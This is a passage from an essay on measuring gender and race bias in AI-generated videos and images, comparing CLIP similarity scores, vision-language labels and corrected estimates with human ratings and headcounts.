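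In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels bring the full width of the interval below 10 points. However, the corrected share in that example is exactly zero, and their method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. With the same sensitivity (0.9) and specificity (0.7) but a true share of 50 per cent, the variance formula above gives about 640 labels.

The error-rate correction is harder to apply to lopsided occupations. A random sample of 200 videos from an occupation that is 95 per cent men contains about ten women, and the estimate of specificity depends entirely on those ten. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* measured how often models recommend titles missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labelled examples of missing titles, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero. Explicit prompts could supply more videos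 of women, as in the earlier test with known shares, but the program might make different mistakes on those videos.

Occupations can share some information safely. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) uses all the groups to improve the automated predictions, then corrects each group's estimate with its own labels, so each group keeps a valid interval. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, go further and pull each group's corrected estimate towards its automated prediction. This lowers the average error across groups but can make the estimate for an unusual group worse. The doctors in the Sora study may be such a group.

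### Asking a model who is shown

A researcher can avoid association scores altogether by asking a vision-language model who appears in a video. One way to get a probability from such a model is to ask a yes-or-no question and compare the scores it gives the two answers:

probability = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If "yes" scores 2 higher than "no", the probability is 0.88. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* calculates probabilities this way, with an added scaling factor, for race and gender in generated images. The paper has no human labels for those images, so it can't correct the results.

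In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) checked their labels against human judgments. Their VideoBiasEval framework measures who appears in generated videos of 42 activities, such as baking and reading. Three open vision-language models each label the main character's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames per video. Each model's label for the video is decided by majority vote across frames, and the final label by a vote across the three models. Cai and colleagues used three models because labels from single models were unstable and sometimes included attributes that weren't in the video.

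Three people then labelled 400 of the videos. The models' labels matched the human majority on 99.0 per cent of them for gender and 83.3 per cent for ethnicity. The share of men can't differ between two sets of labels by more than the rate at which the labels disagree, so the automated share was within 1 percentage point of the human one in those 400 videos. For an ethnic group, the gap could be as large as 16.7 points. These limits apply to the 400 videos as a whole. If the videos were spread evenly over 42 activities, each activity would have fewer than ten, too few to correct its result.

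Cai and colleagues recalculated the bias measures using only the videos on which people and models agreed, and found little change. The gender score rose from 0.846 to 0.863, equivalent to going from 92 to 93 per cent men. This is reassuring about gender, but it does not correct the results, because dropping the disagreements removes the cases that show which way the models err. A proper correction would have used the difference between the human and automated shares in all 400 videos.

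They attribute many of the disagreements about ethnicity to faces that were visible for only a few frames, which the models detected and people missed or guessed at. The models may be right if the aim is to record everything in the file, but if the aim is to record what viewers perceive, a face that they miss shouldn't count.

Later studies vary in how well their automated judges match people. The Gemini labels that Zhong and colleagues used understated the gender imbalance. When Dai and colleagues compared stereotype ratings, two models reversed the human raters' ordering of the stereotyped picture and its opposite, one in 12 of 100 scenes and the other in 16. Rating a stereotype is harder than naming a gender, but these disagreements are a reason to check automated labels against human ones separately for each new question.

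Some researchers object to automated gender labels, however accurate. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, agree that such labels reinforce the idea that gender is binary and readable from a face. They argue that the labels can still give valid totals for measuring discrimination against women, though not against transgender and nonbinary people. They would allow automated labels only when no reasonable alternative would bring the same benefit.

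### When to label everything

In a study the size of the Sora one, people can label every video. The 24 occupation and award sets with ordinary prompts contain 720 videos, far fewer than the 3,000 or so labels needed to correct 17 occupations separately. Three raters per video would give 2,160 labels, or about nine hours of work at 15 seconds each. The share of men among those 720 videos would then have no sampling error, but with 30 videos per set, what Sora usually generates would still be uncertain.

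Researchers have also labelled larger collections by hand. For *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026), four of the researchers labelled about 2,400 generated images as biased, counter-biased or neutral. Each image had one rater, because a trial on 390 images had given a Cohen's kappa of 0.98. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), two people labelled every image for gender, ethnicity and apparent age. They saw the images one at a time in random order, without knowing whether the original or the modified generator had made them.

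Correction becomes worthwhile when each occupation has thousands of videos, because the number of human labels needed for a given margin of error doesn't grow with the collection. The classifier also has to be accurate enough. For the error-rate correction, the condition Lee and colleagues derive implies that a classifier equally accurate for men and women must be right at least 85 per cent of the time to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, even with unlimited automated labels. At 95 per cent accuracy, it does so for any true share of men between about 6 and 94 per cent. Outside that range, nearly everyone in the videos is of one gender, and a modest random sample labelled by people gives a more precise estimate.

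## Whether similarity can stand in for human perception

Sun and colleagues' association scores could support three claims about Sora. The scores might show who is visible in the videos, such as how many of the doctors look like men. They might show what viewers think of the people on screen, such as whether they find videos of one group more pleasant than those of another. Or they might predict harm, such as people finding it harder to picture anyone else winning a Nobel Prize after watching many videos of White male physicists. If raters count 28 men among 30 doctors, their count is evidence about who is visible, but not about whether the men look likeable or whether the videos changed the raters' own ideas about doctors.

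### Three kinds of validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies to computer systems a vocabulary that social scientists use to distinguish such claims. Social scientists call what a researcher wants to measure a construct. People can observe some constructs, such as height, almost directly, though they still have to decide whether to include shoes. Researchers have to infer others, such as socioeconomic status, from signs such as income and education. Measuring who is visible in a video is more like measuring height, because viewers can look and count, while measuring attitudes or harm is more like measuring socioeconomic status.

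Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity. Three matter most for similarity scores.

| Aspect | Question | Possible test of a gender score for videos |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with well-validated measures of the same thing? | Compare the scores with headcounts |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Change only the clothes and rescore the videos |
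| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that were not used to calculate it? | Ask viewers of high-scoring and low-scoring videos who they expect doctors to be |

Some US health-care programmes used predicted cost to decide which patients most needed extra care. This measure had poor discriminant validity because cost reflected access to care as well as need. Black patients had lower past costs than White patients with comparable needs, and only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black. The gender score for the Sora doctors has a similar problem if, as Sun and colleagues think, it responded to clothing as well as to gender.

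Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give a false sense of security. Two versions of CLIP might give a video of a doctor similar scores because both respond to the white coat.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a check of whether a measure predicts outcomes of its own construct better than outcomes of another. Researchers could run this check on the Sora files by having raters count the men, the people in white coats, and the people who look over 50 in each set. The gender score should correlate best with the number of men, but there is no principled threshold for how much better the correlation has to be. Separating gender from race would also be difficult if the sets with the most men also had the most European Americans.

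Testing for harm requires evidence from the people who might be affected. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which introduced a measure of gender stereotypes in search rankings, had no user study, so it left the measure's predictive validity open. The Sora study has the same gap. Evidence from language models is not encouraging, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that bias scores for embeddings did not correlate with bias in the applications built on them.

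### Human readers and word counts for eight professions

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) turned these ideas into eight tests for measures of bias in language, six for validity and two for reliability. The tests do not include discriminant validity, the kind in doubt for the Sora doctors.

To test convergent validity, the researchers used human judgement as the standard because they considered no earlier measure credible enough. People read passages from English Wikipedia that mentioned one of eight professions and judged whether each passage associated the profession with women or men. An automated version counted a passage as female if it contained a word from a female list and none from a male list, and as male if the reverse was true.

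Positive values in the table indicate an association with women. The last column is a cosine score from word2vec, a set of ready-made word embeddings.

| Profession | Human readers | Word count | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Nurse | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Dancer | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Librarian | −0.11 | −0.28 | 0.18 |
| Pilot | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Soldier | −0.47 | −0.36 | −0.04 |
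| Carpenter | −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.13 |
| Businessman | −0.50 | −0.34 | −0.17 |

The word count matched the readers' judgments of the direction of bias for all eight professions. The Spearman correlation between the word count and the readers' judgments was 0.73 for single sentences and 0.90 for passages of three sentences. In a separate check, five researchers labelled 40 passages with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79.

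The bias scores agree less well in size than their correlation suggests. Each score seems to be the female share of the gendered passages minus one half. If so, readers associated nurses with women in 87 per cent of those passages, compared with only 60 per cent by word count.

The example of librarians shows why people should judge the same material as the program. Most US librarians are women, and word2vec gives "librarian" a female score. But Wikipedia mostly discusses librarians in senior posts that men have usually held, such as Librarian of Congress, and the Wikipedia score leans male. A researcher who checked that score against employment figures might have called it an error, but people who read the passages also found a male lean.

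This is good evidence for the word count, but not for cosine similarity. No one read the text behind the word2vec scores, so there are no human judgements to compare with the last column.

Bommasani and Liang tested the predictive validity of embedding scores using US labour statistics for 104 professions. The score from the 2017 word test had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in women's employment across the twentieth century and 0.51 with differences between professions in 2010. Their own measure had correlations of 0.83 and 0.42. Another measure had a correlation of −0.65 with the historical changes, probably because it added a word's similarities to men and women instead of subtracting one from the other. The choice of formula could therefore reverse the sign of the correlation, even with the same kind of embeddings.

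They treat this as predictive validity because hiring is a different behaviour from writing. By the same reasoning, the correlation of 0.93 between Sora's gender scores and the US workforce is also evidence of predictive validity.

### Forty-three CLIP models and 1,004 faces

CLIP's similarities have been tested more directly against human judgements of faces. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 CLIP models with human ratings of 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes, using a sliding scale between opposites such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy".

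For each face, the researchers took CLIP's similarity to one description and subtracted its similarity to another:

association = cos(face, "a photo of someone who is trustworthy") − cos(face, "a photo of someone who is devious")

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the associations and the average human ratings across all faces. The table gives the mean correlation for models trained on datasets of three sizes.

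| Attribute | 80 million images | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Asian | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Black | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Skin colour | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

CLIP did well on gender at every size, which supports using it to judge who is visible. It did much worse on trustworthiness, where only models trained on the largest dataset reproduced the human pattern more than slightly. Two CLIP models could therefore classify a person's gender the same way but rate how trustworthy the person looks very differently.

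No one can see from a photograph whether a person is trustworthy. A high correlation for trustworthiness would mean that CLIP had learned an impression people share, which may well be a prejudice. Wolfe and colleagues stress that the correlation would not make the model's inference accurate.

CLIP matched human ratings of an attribute better when those ratings were more reliable, with a correlation between reliability and match of 0.72 to 0.76 in the three families of models tested. In a regression, human reliability predicted the match far better than dataset size did, and the number of parameters made no detectable difference. Part of this link is statistical, because no score can correlate strongly with ratings that are mostly noise. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that it also arises because captions carry the impressions that a society shares. In either case, when raters agree little with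 each other, similarity will probably be a poor substitute for their ratings.

However, high agreement among raters does not guarantee that CLIP will match their ratings. People rated the attributes Black, White and skin colour reliably enough that CLIP should have matched them better than it did.

### Whether the prompts explain the results for race

The wording of the prompts could be the cause. CLIP handles negation badly, so Wolfe and colleagues avoided descriptions such as "not white". For ethnic groups, they instead subtracted the similarity to "a photo of someone", which names no opposite, whereas gender had two clear opposites, male and female.

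The missing opposite can't be the whole explanation. The prompts for Asian and Hispanic faces also had no opposite, and both reached 0.82. Skin colour had two opposite prompts, "dark skin color" and "light skin color", but reached only 0.36.

A more likely problem is that "black" and "white" are also colour words. In captions they can describe a shirt, a wall or a whole photograph, while "Asian" and "Hispanic" nearly always describe people or their culture. "Dark" and "light" can refer to lighting as well as skin. Caption writers may also rarely mention that someone is White, which would give CLIP few examples to learn from. Wolfe and colleagues did not test these explanations, but they acknowledge that different prompts could change the results.

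The correlation for White also varied widely between models around its average of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The best of the models trained on two billion images reached 0.45, so others must have had negative correlations. In the 2026 test on cropped faces described earlier, CLIP matched the race named in the prompt at least 95 per cent of the time when it chose between named groups. That test used other images and models, but it suggests that comparing groups directly helps. Wolfe and colleagues released their data and code, so other researchers could subtract the similarity to "Black" from the similarity to "White" and see how much the correlation rises.

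The low correlations for Black and White faces show that CLIP's success with gender is not evidence that it will succeed with race. They don't show that the Sora study's race scores were wrong. That study compared videos with videos, so the ambiguity of colour words did not affect those scores directly, and its reference sets contrasted two named groups.

### Pleasant scenes and pleasant people

Wolfe and colleagues also tested the nine OpenAI models on all 900 photographs in OASIS, the collection from which Sun and colleagues picked ten subjects. They compared each photograph with "a photo of something good" and "a photo of something bad". The correlations with human pleasantness ratings were between 0.67 and 0.78.

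This is better evidence than the ten Sora subjects provide, because the photographs include middling ratings as well as extreme ones. CLIP apparently captures degrees of pleasantness across many kinds of scene. But photographs ranging from lakes to injuries vary far more than ordinary faces do, and CLIP's weaker results for attractiveness and trustworthiness suggest that its success with scenes doesn't fully carry over to people.

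Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied associations between groups and pleasantness in 131 CLIP models. They ran 26 tests on each model, using every combination of words and images as targets and reference sets. The direction of the association matched documented human associations in 78.86 per cent of the 3,406 tests.

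In the table, positive values mean that the first group is closer to pleasant things. The human figures come from published Implicit Association Tests.

| Comparison | Human effect size | Mean CLIP effect size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers against insects | 1.35 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Instruments against weapons | 1.66 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| European against African Americans | 1.17 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
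| Women against men | 0.02 to 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young against old people | 1.42 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Ghate and colleagues caution against comparing the human and model magnitudes directly, but the table shows that the two comparisons without people raise the overall match rate. They account for 8 of the 26 tests, and almost all their results must have been positive. If all were, the match rate for the other 18 tests was about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models are also not independent, since many share training data.

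Age was the least consistent category. CLIP models tended to associate pleasantness with older people in pictures and with younger people in text. The average effect was negative for pictures of young and old people, whether the models compared them with other pictures or with words. For race, the average effect was negative when the models compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words.

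People are documented to link pleasantness with women more than with men. The average CLIP result had the same direction in all four combinations of words and images, but it was weak. The mean was 0.36 and the standard deviation was 0.46, so about a fifth of the results would link pleasantness more with men if they were normally distributed. In three of the four combinations, models that did better on a standard set of image tasks also tended to associate men more with pleasantness, with correlations between −0.27 and −0.51. A newer and more capable CLIP model might therefore produce a different gender result for the same pictures.

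Training data had the clearest effect. Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality had effect sizes an estimated 0.61 higher than models trained on Conceptual 12M, a smaller dataset that replaces people's names with a placeholder. The type of model and its number of parameters made no significant difference.

The finding that Sora's videos of European Americans and women are more pleasant may come partly from CLIP. In these results, CLIP models on average favoured the same two groups when both targets and reference sets were pictures that did not come from Sora. One control would be to score photographs of real people with matching expressions, clothes and lighting, then compare the result with the effect size for the Sora videos. Another would be to ask people how pleasant they find each video.

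### Crowd ratings of occupation words

Research on word embeddings offers a way to separate stereotypes from facts. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) placed occupations along a line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and philosopher were near the "he" end. They also collected crowd ratings of how strongly people associate occupations with women or men.

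*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) used those ratings to test whether embeddings reflect stereotypes or the makeup of the workforce. Its score was the difference between a word's distance from the average male word and its distance from the average female word. The crowd ratings explained 66 per cent of the variation in the scores for occupations, and women's share of the workforce explained 41 per cent. When the researchers put both into one regression, the crowd ratings remained significant (p < 0.00001) and the workforce figures did not (p > 0.2).

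The embeddings therefore seem closer to what people think of an occupation than to who does it. Garg and colleagues note that the crowd workers lived in the United States and may not represent its population. A similar regression for the Sora videos could include headcounts, stereotype ratings and employment figures, though 17 occupations may be too few to separate three such closely related measures.

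Garg and colleagues also make one of the better cases for magnitude. Occupations with equal numbers of women and men scored near zero, and a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce about 12 per cent female in every decade they studied. The Sora scores lack such a stable conversion. However, workforce shares explained less than half of the variation between occupations, so the conversion would be rough for any single occupation. When Bommasani and Liang tested the distance measure with different word lists, its correlation with changes over the decades was only 0.13.

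Predictions of attitudes are weaker. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, found that the word test gave the right direction in four well-known comparisons but correlated with their magnitude at only 0.26. Across 95 Implicit Association Tests on subjects such as dogs and cats, it explained 13 per cent of the variation in people's average scores. A model trained to predict human pleasantness ratings of words from their embeddings explained 26 per cent on the same tests. The embeddings contained more information about attitudes than the cosine score captured, but extracting it required human ratings.

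A correlation with attitudes can also be spurious, even when it looks like predictive validity. In the earlier example, van Loon and colleagues used 1.12 billion tweets to score 214 US metropolitan areas on how much closer White names were than Black names to pleasant words. Areas with higher scores had more implicit and explicit racial bias (r = 0.23 for both), but they also had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less residential segregation, the opposite of what one would expect if the score measured racial bias.

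Name frequency explained all five results. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones, and Black names appeared less often on Twitter in places where fewer Black people lived. Once the researchers controlled for that frequency, every coefficient was between −0.12 and 0.10 and none was significant. The score had failed on discriminant validity, which the researchers could show only because they had measured name frequency.

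### A survey experiment with readers

All of these studies compare scores with evidence from outside the text. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (2025) examined whether readers notice the associations that an embedding score detects in a text. It uses the term "semantic validity" for how well a measure matches the meaning a text has for its audience. For generated videos, that audience is the viewers.

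The researchers searched German news articles for implicit links between Italians and either fear or admiration. An implicit link needs two sentences. For example, one might mention an Italian actor and another might call an actor's performance admirable, so that "Italian" and "admirable" are connected only through "actor". The researchers built 347 such pairs for each emotion, along with neutral pairs. They found too few suitable sentences linking Italians with fear, so they took sentences about Spanish people and changed the nationality.

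They removed all other mentions of Italians from the articles, inserted one group of pairs at a time, and trained new embeddings 100 times for each group. As expected, the median scores moved towards fear or admiration, with the neutral pairs in between.

Next, 1,937 people each read 50 sentences from one group and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians. Compared with readers of the neutral sentences, readers of the fear sentences saw a more negative portrayal and readers of the admiration sentences saw a more positive one. The sentence group explained 20 per cent of the variation in perceived positivity, 21 per cent in admiration and 16 per cent in fear. Contrary to one prediction, the admiration sentences did not make Italians seem less frightening than the neutral ones did. A score that places fear and admiration at opposite ends of one scale can't represent that result.

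This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text and both the scores and the readers' judgments changed. But the sentences came from the extremes, like the occupations in a video study that compares nurses with pilots. The study covered one nationality and three levels of association, so it can't show how much a given difference in scores matters to readers. It also measured how readers thought the text portrayed Italians, not whether it changed their own attitudes.

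A video version could vary the share of women among generated doctors, score the videos, and ask viewers to estimate how many of the doctors were women. Asking the same viewers about real doctors a week later would begin to test for harm.

### What speaks for similarity

The main attraction of embedding similarity is scale. Garg and colleagues could measure stereotypes in the language of 1910, when no one ran crowd surveys. An auditor could likewise score every video a generator produces, including millions that no rater will watch.

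Similarity is also cheaper than human ratings. Wolfe and colleagues estimate that the ratings behind their study of faces cost tens of thousands of dollars, whereas CLIP's associations are a by-product of its training. Cost is a good reason to automate trait ratings or very large audits, but not to skip headcounts in a study as small as the Sora one, where they would take about nine hours.

Similarity scores also have the advantage of being repeatable. The same model will give the same file the same score next year, while a new group of raters may come from another country or use the categories differently. Jacobs and Wallach treat this consistency as a requirement for a good measure, and describe a teacher whose official effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in one year. But a measure can be consistently wrong, and rescoring the Sora doctors with the same model and reference videos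 would reproduce the near-zero result.

A stable error does less damage when the aim is to track change. As before, let m and w be the average scores of videos of men and women in an occupation. If the share of men changes by Δp and nothing else changes, then

change in mean score = (m − w) × Δp

Comparing two versions of a generator is easier to justify than judging one version on its own, because the misplaced zero point cancels when one mean score is subtracted from the other. In the earlier doctor example, m − w is 0.021, so a fall of 0.0042 in the mean score would indicate a fall of 20 percentage points in the share of men. The comparison fails if the new version also changes the doctors' clothing, so people would still need to label a sample from each version.

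Similarity is most dependable for broad patterns that people widely share. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant things in nearly all of Ghate and colleagues' tests, and CLIP matched people well on gender, age and happiness in Wolfe and colleagues' study. For patterns like these, a score can help researchers decide where to look first.

### What speaks against it

A similarity score represents at most one averaged viewer. If half of a group rates a face 7 for trustworthiness and the other half rates it 1, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had chosen 4. Wolfe and colleagues compared CLIP with averages of this kind, taken from mostly White raters. In the survey experiment, about four-fifths of the variation in ratings was among people who had read the same kind of sentences. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* points out that Italian immigrants might read those sentences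 differently from other Germans, and recommends recruiting more people from targeted groups when the question is harm. Researchers can't use CLIP to find out how a particular group of viewers would respond.

Most scores also reduce people to two categories, even when someone on screen belongs to neither. Garg and colleagues restricted their gender analysis to women and men for technical reasons. Bommasani and Liang's measures can handle several groups at once, so the restriction is avoidable, but their tests used only two genders and three ethnic groups.

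The evidence is mostly in English and from Western countries. Ghate and colleagues tested only English words, even on models trained on more than 100 languages. The crowd ratings of occupations and the face ratings came from US participants. Raters in Japan, Sweden and the United States disagree about the race of people in photographs, so a score that matches American viewers' judgments may not match those of viewers elsewhere.

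Scoring images with CLIP is circular when the generator also uses CLIP. Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so an association in CLIP can influence both the picture and its score. A male score for pictures of doctors could then be correct, but it would not be independent evidence about the generator.

The problem is worse for systems that use CLIP similarity as a training target, such as the image generator VQGAN-CLIP. Such a system could add short hair and a tie until the picture's CLIP similarity to "a man" is high, while people still see a woman. Switching to another version of CLIP may not help much, because many open versions were trained on LAION data that was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. Human raters would catch the mistake because they judge the picture without using CLIP.
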